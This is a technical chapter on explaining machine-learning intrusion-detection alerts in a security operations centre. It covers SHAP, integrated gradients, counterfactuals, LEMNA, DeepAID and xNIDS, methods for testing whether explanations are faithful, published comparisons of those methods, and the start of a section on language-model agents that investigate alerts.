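Suppose the analyst discovers that a faulty sensor misrecorded the durations and the connections were of normal length. The first detector's score would fall to 0.30 and the second's to 0.575. Subtracting the 0.325 share from 0.90 would give 0.575 for both, which is wrong for the first detector.

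Engineers can avoid this by showing three numbers: 0.25 for destinations, 0.05 for short connections and 0.55 for the combination. 80 features form thousands of pairs, so they would have to show only the largest joint effects.

### How SHAP makes the calculation practical

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every combination of features. With 80 features, there are 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is Lundberg and Lee's framework for estimating these values with less computation.

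Most detectors cannot run with missing values, so SHAP also needs a definition of "unknown". Lundberg and Lee use the detector's average score over the possible values of the unknown features. In practice, engineers usually take these values from a sample of background flows.

| Version | Models it works with | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Fits a linear model to sampled combinations, as LIME does, but with different weights |
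| Linear SHAP | Linear models | Multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from its average |
| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | Passes approximate contributions back through the layers |
| Tree SHAP | Decision trees, including boosted ones | Uses the branches of the trees directly |

Kernel SHAP gives a combination of s features, out of M, this weight:

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. With four features, combinations of one or three have a weight of 0.25 and combinations of two have a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite when all the features are known or none are, so the linear model must match the detector exactly in those two cases. In the workstation example, these weights change LIME's 0.617 and 0.417 to the Shapley values of 0.525 and 0.325.

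Tree SHAP suits the 500-tree detector. The number of steps it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the tree depth. For 500 trees with 64 end points and six levels each, that is about 1.2 million steps, which take a computer a fraction of a second. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes Tree SHAP's ability to estimate joint effects as well.

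Software for boosted trees often splits the log-odds, rather than the score, into shares. A score of 0.97 corresponds to log-odds of 3.5. If the average log-odds on background traffic is −4, the shares add up to 7.5, which will confuse an analyst who expects them to add up to 0.97.

### Integrated gradients for neural networks

Engineers can explain a neural network more quickly with its gradients, which measure how much the score changes when a feature rises slightly. But the gradient at the alert itself can be misleading. If the score stops rising after 100 destinations, its gradient at 180 is zero, as though the number of destinations did not matter.

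Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the alert. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the share of feature i as:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the alert, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the alert. For the workstation, an engineer could proceed as follows:

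1. Choose a baseline, such as 12 destinations and a median duration of 8 seconds.
2. Create a series of records between the baseline and the alert. The halfway record has 96 destinations and a duration of 4.1 seconds.
3. Calculate the gradient for each feature at every record and take the average.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the alert and the baseline.

The shares add up to the difference between the two scores. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if the error is too large. The method does not work on the 500-tree detector because that detector's score changes in jumps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

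Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method gives each number half. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also say that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features, so it has the same weakness as the shares of 0.525 and 0.325.

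Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness again under four different sets of conditions. Such proofs describe how a method behaves, but they don't establish that analysts in a SOC need those properties.

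### How the baseline changes the answer

Each of these attributions depends on what the alert is compared with, and a different comparison can reverse the result. The Shapley values above used ordinary office traffic to fill in unknown features. Suppose the engineer instead uses traffic from network administrators' machines, which often contact many destinations but have longer connections. The detector's score is now 0.25 with neither feature known, 0.30 with destinations only, 0.75 with short connections only and 0.90 with both.

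| Background traffic | Starting score | Share of destinations | Share of short connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All office machines | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.325 |
| Administrators' machines | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Both rows are correct. The upper row shows why the workstation scored higher than a typical office machine, and the lower row shows why it scored higher than a typical administrator's machine. The lower row is probably more useful if the workstation belongs to an administrator. However, an analyst can't interpret either row without knowing which background the engineer chose.

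Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. Network traffic has no obvious equivalent. A record full of zeros has connections lasting zero seconds, which looks more like a scan than ordinary use. With that baseline, the workstation's short connections would get almost no credit, because their median of 0.2 seconds is close to zero. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) described the choice of baseline as an open research question.

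Filling in features separately can also create impossible records, such as one that combines the workstation's 180 destinations with another machine's total of 15 connections. The detector's score for such a record means little. Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids this by averaging only over values that are plausible given the known features, but it can then give a share of the score to a feature the detector ignores. If 70% of a machine's connections had no reply, the machine probably contacted many destinations, so knowing that percentage raises the expected score even if the detector never uses it.

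A practical choice is to build the background using recent traffic from machines with the same role, and to record the sample used. Otherwise an explanation may change from month to month even though the detector has not.

### Finding a change that would cancel the alert

A counterfactual avoids dividing the score altogether. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had in mind people refused a loan, who might learn that they would have got it with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The method looks for an altered record, x′, that gives a desired score, y′, while staying as close as possible to the original, x. It minimises:

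λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a score far from the target, and the second penalises large changes. The program increases λ until the score is close enough. It starts from several random points because a single search can get stuck in a local minimum. The different results can serve as alternative explanations.

The distance d determines which change counts as small. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of its values from their median. Suppose either of two changes would bring the workstation's score just below the threshold of 0.90:

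| Change | Plain distance | MAD | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations from 180 to 60 | 120 | 4 | 30 |
| Median bytes sent from 120 to 1,500 | 1,380 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

The closest counterfactual changes the destinations under plain distance but the bytes under weighted distance, because bytes vary much more from machine to machine. The analyst may well find the change in destinations more informative. Wachter and colleagues accept that several counterfactuals are often more helpful than the closest one alone.

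The search can return nonsensical values unless engineers restrict it. In one test, a network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The dataset coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as −0.3. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Changing the distance formula produced sensible grades. In a SOC, the program must keep counts as whole numbers and change related features together, since a machine cannot contact fewer destinations without changing any other measurement.

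Wachter and colleagues searched with a gradient-based optimiser, which would not work directly on boosted trees. An engineer could instead try 20 typical values for each of 80 features, which takes 1,600 runs of the detector. Trying every pair of features this way would take about 1.3 million runs.

A counterfactual shows an analyst how close an alert was to the threshold. If the alert would not have fired had the workstation contacted 178 destinations, the case was borderline. The analyst cannot change what the workstation did, whereas a refused borrower can act on a counterfactual by earning more. An intruder could also act on one by changing their behavior to avoid an alert, so a SOC has good reason to keep its counterfactuals confidential.

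### LEMNA and features that depend on their neighbours

LIME and SHAP were general methods, and security researchers soon found data they handled badly. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) studied recurrent networks that read a program's bytes in order and mark where each function begins. LIME assumes that features are independent and that the model behaves almost linearly near the input, but neither assumption holds well for these networks. Small errors in an explanation also do more harm here than in a photograph, because highlighting one wrong byte can mislead an analyst completely.

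LEMNA also creates variations and has the model label them, but it fits several linear models at once, each covering part of the area around the input. It then takes the important features from the linear model that best fits the input. It also limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring positions can differ, a technique called fused lasso:

|β₂ − β₁| + |β₃ − β₂| + … + |βₙ − βₙ₋₁| ≤ S

For example, many functions in 32-bit Linux programs begin with the three bytes 55 89 E5. Without the limit S on the differences between neighbouring coefficients, these bytes might have coefficients of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.28, with differences totalling 0.48. A small S would push the coefficients towards a common value, so the analyst would see the three bytes as a unit.

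Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on this task and on malware in PDF files, and reported much higher fidelity than existing methods. They also used it to find the causes of errors and create training examples to correct them. LEMNA groups neighbouring features, which suits bytes better than tables of flows, where the order of columns such as "bytes sent" and "destinations" is arbitrary.

### DeepAID and detectors that have never seen an attack

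An anomaly detector trained only on normal traffic has no attack class, so LIME, which explains why a classifier chose one class over another, does not fit it well. Listing the features that an autoencoder reconstructed worst can mislead engineers, because an autoencoder mixes its inputs and one strange value can make it reconstruct several ordinary ones badly.

*DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead searches for a reference, which is a record that the detector classifies as normal and that is close to the anomaly, differing in only a few features. The explanation lists those differences. For the workstation, it might read "180 destinations, against 14 in the nearest normal record". The search resembles a counterfactual search, but it looks for a record that the autoencoder can rebuild well.

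Han and colleagues built versions for three kinds of data and applied them to Kitsune, the packet detector made of small autoencoders; DeepLog, which flags improbable sequences of log entries; and GLGV, which detects unusual logins between machines. For DeepLog, the reference is a sequence of log entries that the model rates as probable.

They also added a component called Distiller, which stores explanations and analysts' feedback in a finite-state machine, a simple model of states and the transitions between them. If an analyst marks a nightly backup as harmless, Distiller can recognise a similar explanation later. This is meant to reduce repeated false alarms, but a SOC would have to check that an intruder could not hide behind an approved pattern.

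### xNIDS and rules that block traffic

An explanation can also help a SOC respond. *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses network detectors that label traffic malicious without showing whether to block one flow or the whole machine. Operators are unwilling to act on the label alone because a wrong block is harmful. xNIDS explains the detection and then generates defence rules from the explanation.

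Wei and colleagues identify two problems with earlier methods. Detectors often use previous traffic, so changing only the current packet may barely affect the score. Features in a table also depend on one another in ways that fit neither LIME's assumption that features are independent nor LEMNA's assumption that neighbouring features are similar. Their method, xNIDS, therefore samples changes to the recent history and accounts for dependencies between features.

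An attribution is hard to convert into a firewall rule because a firewall can match addresses, ports and protocols but usually cannot match "a median duration of 0.2 seconds over five minutes". A narrow rule for the workstation might block its connections to one port for an hour, while a broad one would disconnect it from the network.

Shortcuts become more dangerous when the SOC turns explanations into blocking rules. Suppose a detector has learned to recognise attacks by a packet's time-to-live value, as the models trained on one university's recordings did. A faithful explanation would identify that field, and a rule based on it could block every machine with the same operating system. Before enforcing a rule, the SOC should replay it on recent traffic, count the legitimate connections it would have blocked, and give it an expiry time.

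### What systems used in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the general methods, even though specialised ones exist. *L-XAIDS* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) builds on LIME, adding decision trees and ELI5, which ranks features across a whole dataset. The system reached 85% accuracy on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of attack traffic, and displayed the ten most important features. The 2026 forensic system described earlier pairs boosted trees with SHAP. Researchers probably keep choosing LIME and SHAP because they are free, work with many models and don't require redesigning the detector.

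Some recent work focuses on making the results meaningful to analysts. *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2024) observes that practitioners hesitate to deploy deep-learning detectors because they are black boxes. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, which explains such detectors' alerts in terms that match analysts' knowledge of the field. Other systems have a language model write the explanation, which raises separate problems that a later section covers.

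Published research is a poor guide to what SOCs run. In their 2026 survey of alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of the 87 core studies had production or field evidence. The rest relied mainly on public benchmarks, simulations or limited data.

### From feature names to evidence

An analyst who sees an attribution such as "destinations: 0.525" still has to find out what happened. A SOC can turn the attribution into evidence by adding information in layers.

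The system should link each feature to the records behind it. For the workstation, clicking on "180 destinations" would open the list of flows. The design must include these links from the start, because nobody can recover the flows from a stored average. When several features measure nearly the same thing, the display can add their shares together. Kitsune, for instance, calculates each statistic over five periods, and an analyst rarely needs to see all five versions.

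Someone who knows the protocol has to explain what the records imply. A machine opens a TCP connection by sending a request. An acceptance means a service is listening, and a refusal means the machine exists but the port is closed. No reply usually means a firewall dropped the request or no machine has that address. An inventory tool working from an up-to-date list should get mostly replies, so the 70% of connection attempts that got no reply suggest that a program was guessing addresses, though some legitimate tools also do this.

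**Known attack techniques.** MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, lists this kind of search as "network service discovery". The name lets the analyst find the right playbook and look for the steps that often follow, such as logins to the machines that replied. An attack is still only a hypothesis, because harmless scanning fits the same entry.

**Facts about the organisation.** The asset database shows the machine's role and any planned maintenance.

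If each connection went to a different machine, the finished explanation might read:

> This workstation tried to reach Windows file sharing (port 445) on 180 machines in five minutes. It usually contacts 12 destinations. 126 connections received no reply. **Added context:** the pattern fits network service discovery, and the asset database does not list this machine as a scanner.

The separate label for added context matters because the detector in the example did not use the port, the ATT&CK entry or the asset database. An analyst who thinks these contributed to the score may count the same evidence twice or trust the detector too much.

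Matching explanations to analysts' knowledge has a similar risk. Guo and colleagues found that their malware and function-start models had learned some well-known rules of the field, which is reassuring if the explanations are faithful. But if designers adjust the wording until every explanation sounds familiar, the explanation of an alert caused by a shortcut will sound familiar too. The display should therefore keep an odd feature, such as a source port, even when it does not fit the rest of the explanation.

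### Computing time at SOC volumes

Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME, using 5,000 variations, explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image-recognition network, took about ten minutes. The table applies these times to the 1,099 daily alerts calculated earlier. The Kernel SHAP row assumes 2,000 combinations, each filled in from 100 background flows. The times for Kernel SHAP and counterfactuals are estimates based on the speed of the forest.

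| Method and model | Detector runs per alert | Time per alert | Time for 1,099 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on the forest | 5,000 | Under 3 seconds | Under 55 minutes |
| LIME on Inception | – | About 10 minutes | About 183 hours |
| Kernel SHAP on the forest | 200,000 | Up to 2 minutes | Up to 37 hours |
| Counterfactuals that change one feature, on the forest | 1,600 | Under 1 second | Under 18 minutes |

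The measured times date from 2016, and neither model was a security detector, so a team should time explanations on its own detector. The measurements show how widely computing time can vary. A SOC would need eight machines running constantly to do 183 hours of computing a day. Ten minutes is twice what an analyst may have for the whole case, so an explanation that takes that long would be useful only in a longer investigation.

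Integrated gradients usually takes much less computation. At the speed Kitsune reached on a Raspberry Pi, computing 300 scores would take less than a tenth of a second. Computing gradients takes a few times longer, but 300 runs would still take under a second. Han and colleagues also made speed a requirement for DeepAID, and in their comparison they rated their own method efficient and LIME and LEMNA inefficient.

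Explaining every event is still impractical. Ndichu and colleagues cite reports of large companies whose SIEMs take in tens of billions of events a day or more. At three seconds each, explaining ten billion events would take one laptop about 950 years. A SOC can instead group related flows, explain one alert per group, and start the calculation when the alert enters the queue so that the result is ready when an analyst opens it. When alerts surge, it can run Tree SHAP or integrated gradients first and leave Kernel SHAP for the cases that analysts escalate.

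## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation can be quick to compute and easy to read but still misdescribe the detector. Analysts cannot tell this from the display, so engineers should test an explanation method on a few hundred past alerts before a SOC relies on it. They should first check whether removing the features it lists changes the detector's output, because an explanation's stability and speed matter little if it lists the wrong features.

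### Removing the top-ranked features

If an explanation is right, replacing the features it ranks highest should lower the score sharply. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, call the resulting measure descriptive accuracy:

DAₖ = f(x with its k top-ranked features set to zero)

They increase k step by step and plot the score. A smaller area under the curve means a better explanation, because the score falls sooner. The simplified detector with two features gives these curves when engineers replace each removed feature with an ordinary office value:

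| Step | Destinations ranked first | Short connections ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top feature removed | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both features removed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Area under the curve (scaled to a width of 1) | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The test supports ranking destinations first, as LIME and the Shapley values both did. It cannot show which of those two methods is better, because the result depends only on the order of the features, not on the size of their shares.

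The drops cannot be used as each feature's share of the rise, because they add up to more than the rise. Removing "many destinations" lowers the score by 0.80 and removing "short connections" lowers it by 0.60, a total of 1.40, but the score rose by only 0.85. The extra 0.55 is the features' joint effect, which counts twice because removing either feature cancels it.

The opposite error occurs when two features carry the same information, because removing either one changes almost nothing. This was the case with the VPN classifier, which could use other header bytes instead. Engineers should therefore remove features in groups as well as one at a time.

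*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that takes the sizes into account. It replaces random sets of features and calculates the correlation between each set's total attribution and the resulting fall in the score. The best possible result is 1. For the workstation, the Shapley shares are exact, yet their correlation across the three possible removals is 0.89. A result below 1 may therefore reflect joint effects that no list of separate shares can express.

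Some researchers retrain the detector after each removal, which measures how well a new detector can perform without the removed features. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, left out the top features during both training and testing. In one case, the accuracy stayed the same or rose. A retrained model can learn to use substitutes, so this result is weak evidence about which features the original model used. To test an explanation of a particular detector, engineers should leave that detector unchanged.

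### Removals that create impossible traffic

Setting a feature to zero does not always remove it. In data about Android apps, a zero for "requests permission to send text messages" is realistic, because many apps never request it. But the workstation could not make 180 connections to zero destinations. Setting its median duration to zero would make the traffic resemble a scan, so the score might not fall, and a correct explanation would then fail the test.

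As with counterfactuals, engineers should change related features together, preferably using values from a real record of ordinary traffic. They can then reject any altered record that breaks a protocol rule or simple arithmetic, such as one whose smallest packet is larger than its largest. Changing features together makes the test coarser, since it can show that a group of features matters without showing which feature is responsible.

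The replacement values should also come from the same background as the explanation. Compared with administrators' machines, the workstation's Shapley shares were 0.10 for destinations and 0.55 for short connections. If engineers test that explanation with office values, removing destinations lowers the score to 0.10 and removing short connections lowers it only to 0.30, so the explanation seems to rank the two features in the wrong order. If they use administrators' values, removing destinations leaves a score of 0.75 and removing short connections leaves 0.30, so the explanation passes.

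### Recomputing the explanation

The next test is stability. Engineers explain the same alert several times and count how many of the top k features two runs share:

overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

LIME and Kernel SHAP depend on random variations, so their results can differ between runs. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on a detector of malicious PDF files and compared the top ten features. The average overlap was 0.45 for LIME and 0.41 for SHAP. Two random lists of ten from the detector's 135 features would share fewer than one feature on average, so both methods did better than chance, but more than half of each list still changed between runs on average. On a detector that read long sequences of program instructions, LIME's overlap was 0.04, or two features out of 50.

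The researchers used only 500 variations for LIME, a tenth of the number in Ribeiro and colleagues' timing test. More variations would probably help but would take more computing time. Methods without random sampling, such as integrated gradients, had an overlap of 1.

Even these methods can give different results from run to run when engineers average explanations over many flows. Arreche and Abdallah found that explanations of a single flow were identical in every run, but when they averaged over many flows from CIC-IDS-2017, only 55% to 65% of the top 20 features recurred, depending on the method. They attribute this to chance differences between the samples, so a team that tracks such averages should use the same sample each time.

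Similar alerts should also have similar explanations. Maximum sensitivity measures this by finding the largest change in the explanation among nearby records that receive the same label:

sensitivity = max D(g(x), g(z)), for every z within distance r of x

Here g(x) is the explanation of alert x, and D is the distance between two explanations. Lower sensitivity is better, but a useless method can achieve a perfect sensitivity of zero by giving "many destinations" as the explanation for every alert.

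Engineers can test whether explanations reflect what a detector has learned by replacing its learned weights with random numbers and explaining the same alerts again. The explanations should change greatly because the detector has lost everything it learned. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which some methods' attributions hardly changed.

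### Comparing methods with one another

The overlap formula can also compare two methods applied to the same alert. Warnecke and colleagues compared six methods on a system that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, and each method produced a different top ten. Engineers therefore cannot treat methods as interchangeable, though a difference does not always mean that one is wrong.

Formal explanations are a useful comparison because they identify a set of features that guarantees the detector's output as long as those features keep their values, even if the others change. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared them with LIME and SHAP on CIC-IDS-2017. The average rank correlation was 0.18 for LIME and 0.14 for SHAP, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because the formal ranking had only two levels, in the explanation or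 outside it.

*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports a similar gap for attacks on mobile networks. Several features that appeared in over 80% of the formal explanations had SHAP shares at or near zero.

A Shapley explanation and a formal explanation can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a detector never raises an alert for a registered scanner, and it flags a workstation that, like almost every other office machine, is not registered. Replacing the workstation's registration value with a typical one changes nothing, so "not a registered scanner" gets a Shapley share near zero. A formal explanation must include that condition, because registering the workstation as a scanner would cancel the alert. An analyst studying what made the workstation unusual needs the Shapley result, and an engineer checking which conditions the alert depends on needs the formal explanation.

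### Sparsity, completeness and speed

An explanation is sparse if only a few features have a sizeable share. Warnecke and colleagues scale the shares to run from −1 to 1 and calculate the fraction of features whose share is within a distance r of zero. If 76 of 80 features are within 0.1 of zero, the result at r = 0.1 is 0.95 and the analyst has four features to read. For one malicious Android app, a method called LRP gave 14 features a share above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048 features a share that high.

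Kalakoti and colleagues measure the same property with entropy:

H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the size of feature i's share divided by the total size of all the shares. With natural logarithms, e^H is roughly the number of features the explanation mainly relies on. The reported average H ranged from 2.17 for integrated gradients to 3.03 for LIME, or about 9 and 21 features. Both methods' explanations would need shortening to meet the earlier limit of three measurements per alert. Engineers should then repeat the removal test on the shortened list, because the analyst will see that list.

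Warnecke and colleagues call an explanation method complete if it gives a usable explanation for every possible input. Methods that rely on random variations of an input often fail this test, because they need some of the variations to change the detector's answer. Switching off features rarely makes a benign app look malicious, although switching off a few suspicious ones can make a malicious app look benign. On one Android detector, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their variations classified as malicious, and SHAP's explanation of one benign app consisted entirely of zeros. A SOC might not notice this problem while explaining alerts, but it would matter to an engineer investigating an attack that the detector had called benign.

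"Completeness" has other meanings too. In some papers, it means that the shares add up to the change in score. Arreche and Abdallah use it for the percentage of flows whose predicted class changes when they alter the top features. A team comparing published figures needs to check which definition each paper uses.

Speed is easier to test, but averages can hide slow cases. In Warnecke and colleagues' experiments, LEMNA took three minutes on average but about an hour for the largest app, so engineers should time the largest inputs the detector will receive.

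### The first systematic comparison in security

Warnecke and colleagues applied these tests to four neural networks. Two detected malicious Android apps, one from a list of properties and the other from raw instructions. The third detected malicious PDF files, and the fourth looked for vulnerabilities in source code. The researchers compared three methods that need only a model's outputs (LIME, LEMNA and Kernel SHAP) with three that use a network's internal weights (plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP). LRP passes the network's output score back through the layers to the inputs.

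The averages over the four systems were as follows:

| Method | Area under removal curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 seconds |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 seconds |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 seconds |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 seconds |
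| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 seconds |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 seconds |

The times for the first three methods exclude creating and scoring the variations, so the real gap is wider. Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME when engineers can't access the network's weights. The averages hide some differences between systems. On the source-code system, LIME's area under the removal curve was 0.571, practically the same as the 0.574 for integrated gradients.

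All four systems were neural networks, and none analysed network traffic. The results for SHAP also do not apply to the 500-tree detector, because Tree SHAP does not need random variations of the alert.

### Two comparisons from 2025

Kalakoti and colleagues used real alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. A rule-based system had raised the alerts over 60 days in 2022, and people had labelled groups of them as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to reproduce those labels, and it classified 99.6% of a balanced test set correctly. They then evaluated four explanation methods on 2,000 test cases. One of these methods, DeepLIFT, passes contributions back through the network as LRP does, but measures them against a reference input.

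| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with falls in the score (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.362 | 0.025 | 0.177 | 0.001 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 3.03 | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| Analysts' five features found in the top five | 53% | 47% | 34% | 68% |

DeepLIFT did best on every measure except entropy. Integrated gradients had the weakest correlation here, although it had the best removal results in Warnecke and colleagues' study.

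Arreche and Abdallah ranked the methods differently when they compared LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on neural networks trained on three public network traffic datasets. LRP was best or joint best on four of their six measures, and DeepLIFT on only one. DeepLIFT was also much slower on large batches, taking 22 minutes to explain 10,000 flows from CIC-IDS-2017, while the other two methods took under a second. At that rate, DeepLIFT would still need only about two and a half minutes to explain a day's 1,099 alerts.

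Part of the conflict may come from the software. Arreche and Abdallah ran DeepLIFT using DeepExplainer, a program in the SHAP software library. Kalakoti and colleagues used DeepExplainer for the method they labelled SHAP and a different program for DeepLIFT. The "DeepLIFT" that did poorly in one study may therefore be more like the "SHAP" that came second or third in the other than like that study's "DeepLIFT".

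Results also changed from one dataset to the next within the same study. When Arreche and Abdallah altered the top features of port scans, they recorded these percentages of changed classifications:

| Method | RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | CIC-IDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 100% | 0% |
| DeepLIFT | 0% | 98% |

Arreche and Abdallah altered only the top two features because the software for LRP and integrated gradients ran short of memory. A correct explanation would fail this test if the classification depended on three features. Even so, such large reversals are a good reason for a team to test explanation methods on its own detector. They advise against using any of the three methods in production yet.

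### Why agreement with analysts does not show fidelity

Kalakoti and colleagues also asked the university's SOC analysts which features show that an alert is important. The analysts chose five, including which rule fired and how often it fires each day. The researchers treated these five as the correct answer and concluded that the explanation methods were valid because their explanations overlapped with the analysts' choices.

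This test compares an explanation with what analysts believe, but the detector may work differently. Suppose a detector flags the workstation because of its source port, a shortcut learned from the training data. A faithful explanation would score badly because it would list the source port, and a false explanation could score well by listing destinations and unanswered connections. A program that printed the analysts' five features for every alert would get a perfect score without using the detector.

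One of the agreement measures also has a numerical fault. It divides the total attribution of the analysts' features by the sum of all attributions, which can be close to zero because positive and negative attributions can cancel out. If the analysts' features total 0.60 and the others total −0.59, the result is 0.60 / 0.01, or 60, even though the measure is meant to be a share. DeepLIFT averaged 0.78 on this measure with a standard deviation of 25, so the average carries very little information.

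Bhusal and colleagues show how easily expectations can determine which explanations people accept. They gave a malware specialist explanations of a PDF detector from eight methods. The specialist immediately said they would use only the methods that ranked the position of images first, and would discard any that left such features out. Bhusal and colleagues themselves judged one method, occlusion, poor because it missed well-known signs of malware such as JavaScript, although it scored well on their numerical tests. They took this as evidence that numerical scores can be misleading.

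But occlusion may have been partly right. Its top feature, the time zone in the file's creation date, was also in the top ten for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and Warnecke and colleagues found it among the strongest signs of malware for a similar network. The detector may have relied on the time zone, which would be a shortcut worth investigating.

Analysts' opinions are still useful after an explanation has passed the removal test. If a faithful explanation seems absurd to them, the detector is probably flawed.

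### What to show when methods disagree

Bhusal and colleagues also explained an alert from DeepLog, which detects improbable log sequences. Three methods gave the most weight to the first of ten events, a routine message about receiving data, and three others to a message that a process was ending. DeepAID, which searches for the nearest normal sequence, identified an error message where "verification succeeded" would have been normal.

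A specialist with more than ten years' experience thought the first event should not have ranked highly. The specialist asked for confidence levels because it was hard to choose between the methods without them. This was one person looking at one alert, but an analyst with five minutes per case would find these judgments harder.

Engineers should select one explanation method in advance, using the tests above, and keep it for every alert so that analysts don't have to choose. If analysts could switch between methods, they might settle on whichever explanation supported their first impression. Averaging conflicting explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the result may describe neither the detector nor any real comparison.

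A second method is useful as a check behind the scenes. The team could set a rule that if the two methods share fewer than two of their top three features, the display leaves out the ranking. In its place, the analyst would see the results of rerunning the detector:

> This alert scored 0.90. It would have scored 0.10 with an ordinary number of destinations, or 0.30 with connections of ordinary length. **The ranking of causes is uncertain.** The list of connections and the machine's role are worth checking.

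The analyst can rely on these figures to describe how the detector treats the altered records, if those records are realistic. The display should make clear that the warning concerns only the explanation and does not make the alert more likely to be false. The system can also send the case to the detection engineers, because frequent disagreement may point to strong joint effects or a badly chosen background.

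### Protecting explanations from attackers

Attackers can manipulate explanations and can also use them to learn about a detector and its training data. Warnecke and colleagues rated none of the six methods they examined as robust, although they noted that the known attacks require access to parts of the victim's system and would have to be adapted to security data.

A SOC should therefore treat explanations as sensitive records. Triage analysts need the few measurements behind an alert, while full attributions and exact thresholds can stay with the detection engineers. Customers may need only a description of the suspicious activity. The SOC should log who requests explanations and limit how many each account can obtain. Withholding explanations from analysts altogether would bring back the unexplained alarms that SOC staff complained about to Alahmadi and colleagues.

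Analysts should also have independent evidence before they dismiss an alert. A harmless-looking explanation is not enough, even if a second explanation computed from the same inputs agrees with it. For the workstation, the analyst could check the maintenance schedule, ask the administrator, or look at login records from a separate system. Engineers can recompute a sample of explanations on a protected copy of the detector and investigate any that differ from what analysts saw.

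*Next-Generation Lightweight Explainable AI for Cybersecurity* (Alshudukhi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reviews further defences, including training that makes a model harder to mislead and differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single training record. The noise can make the detector less accurate or its explanations less stable, so engineers should repeat the removal and stability tests after adding it.

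## Explaining the work of language-model agents

An attribution explains a single score, but a language-model agent investigates an alert over several steps, choosing its own queries, and then writes a report. An operator who wants to check the result therefore has to follow the whole investigation. The investigation may still need explaining even though the report gives reasons in fluent prose.

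### How an agent investigates an alert

Many agents use a design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between writing about what it still needs to know and calling a tool to find out. For the workstation that contacted 180 destinations, the work might go like this:

1. **Read the alert.** The agent retrieves the ticket and picks out the machine's address, the time and the reason for the alert.
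2. **Choose a query.** The model writes a request to one of its tools, such as a SIEM search for the workstation's connections that morning.
3. **Collect the records.** Ordinary software runs the query and adds the results to the text that the model reads next.
4. **Weigh them.** The model compares the records with normal activity and with possible causes, such as an inventory tool or an intruder. If it needs more evidence, it goes back to step 2.
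5. **Give a verdict.** The usual choices are benign, malicious and uncertain.
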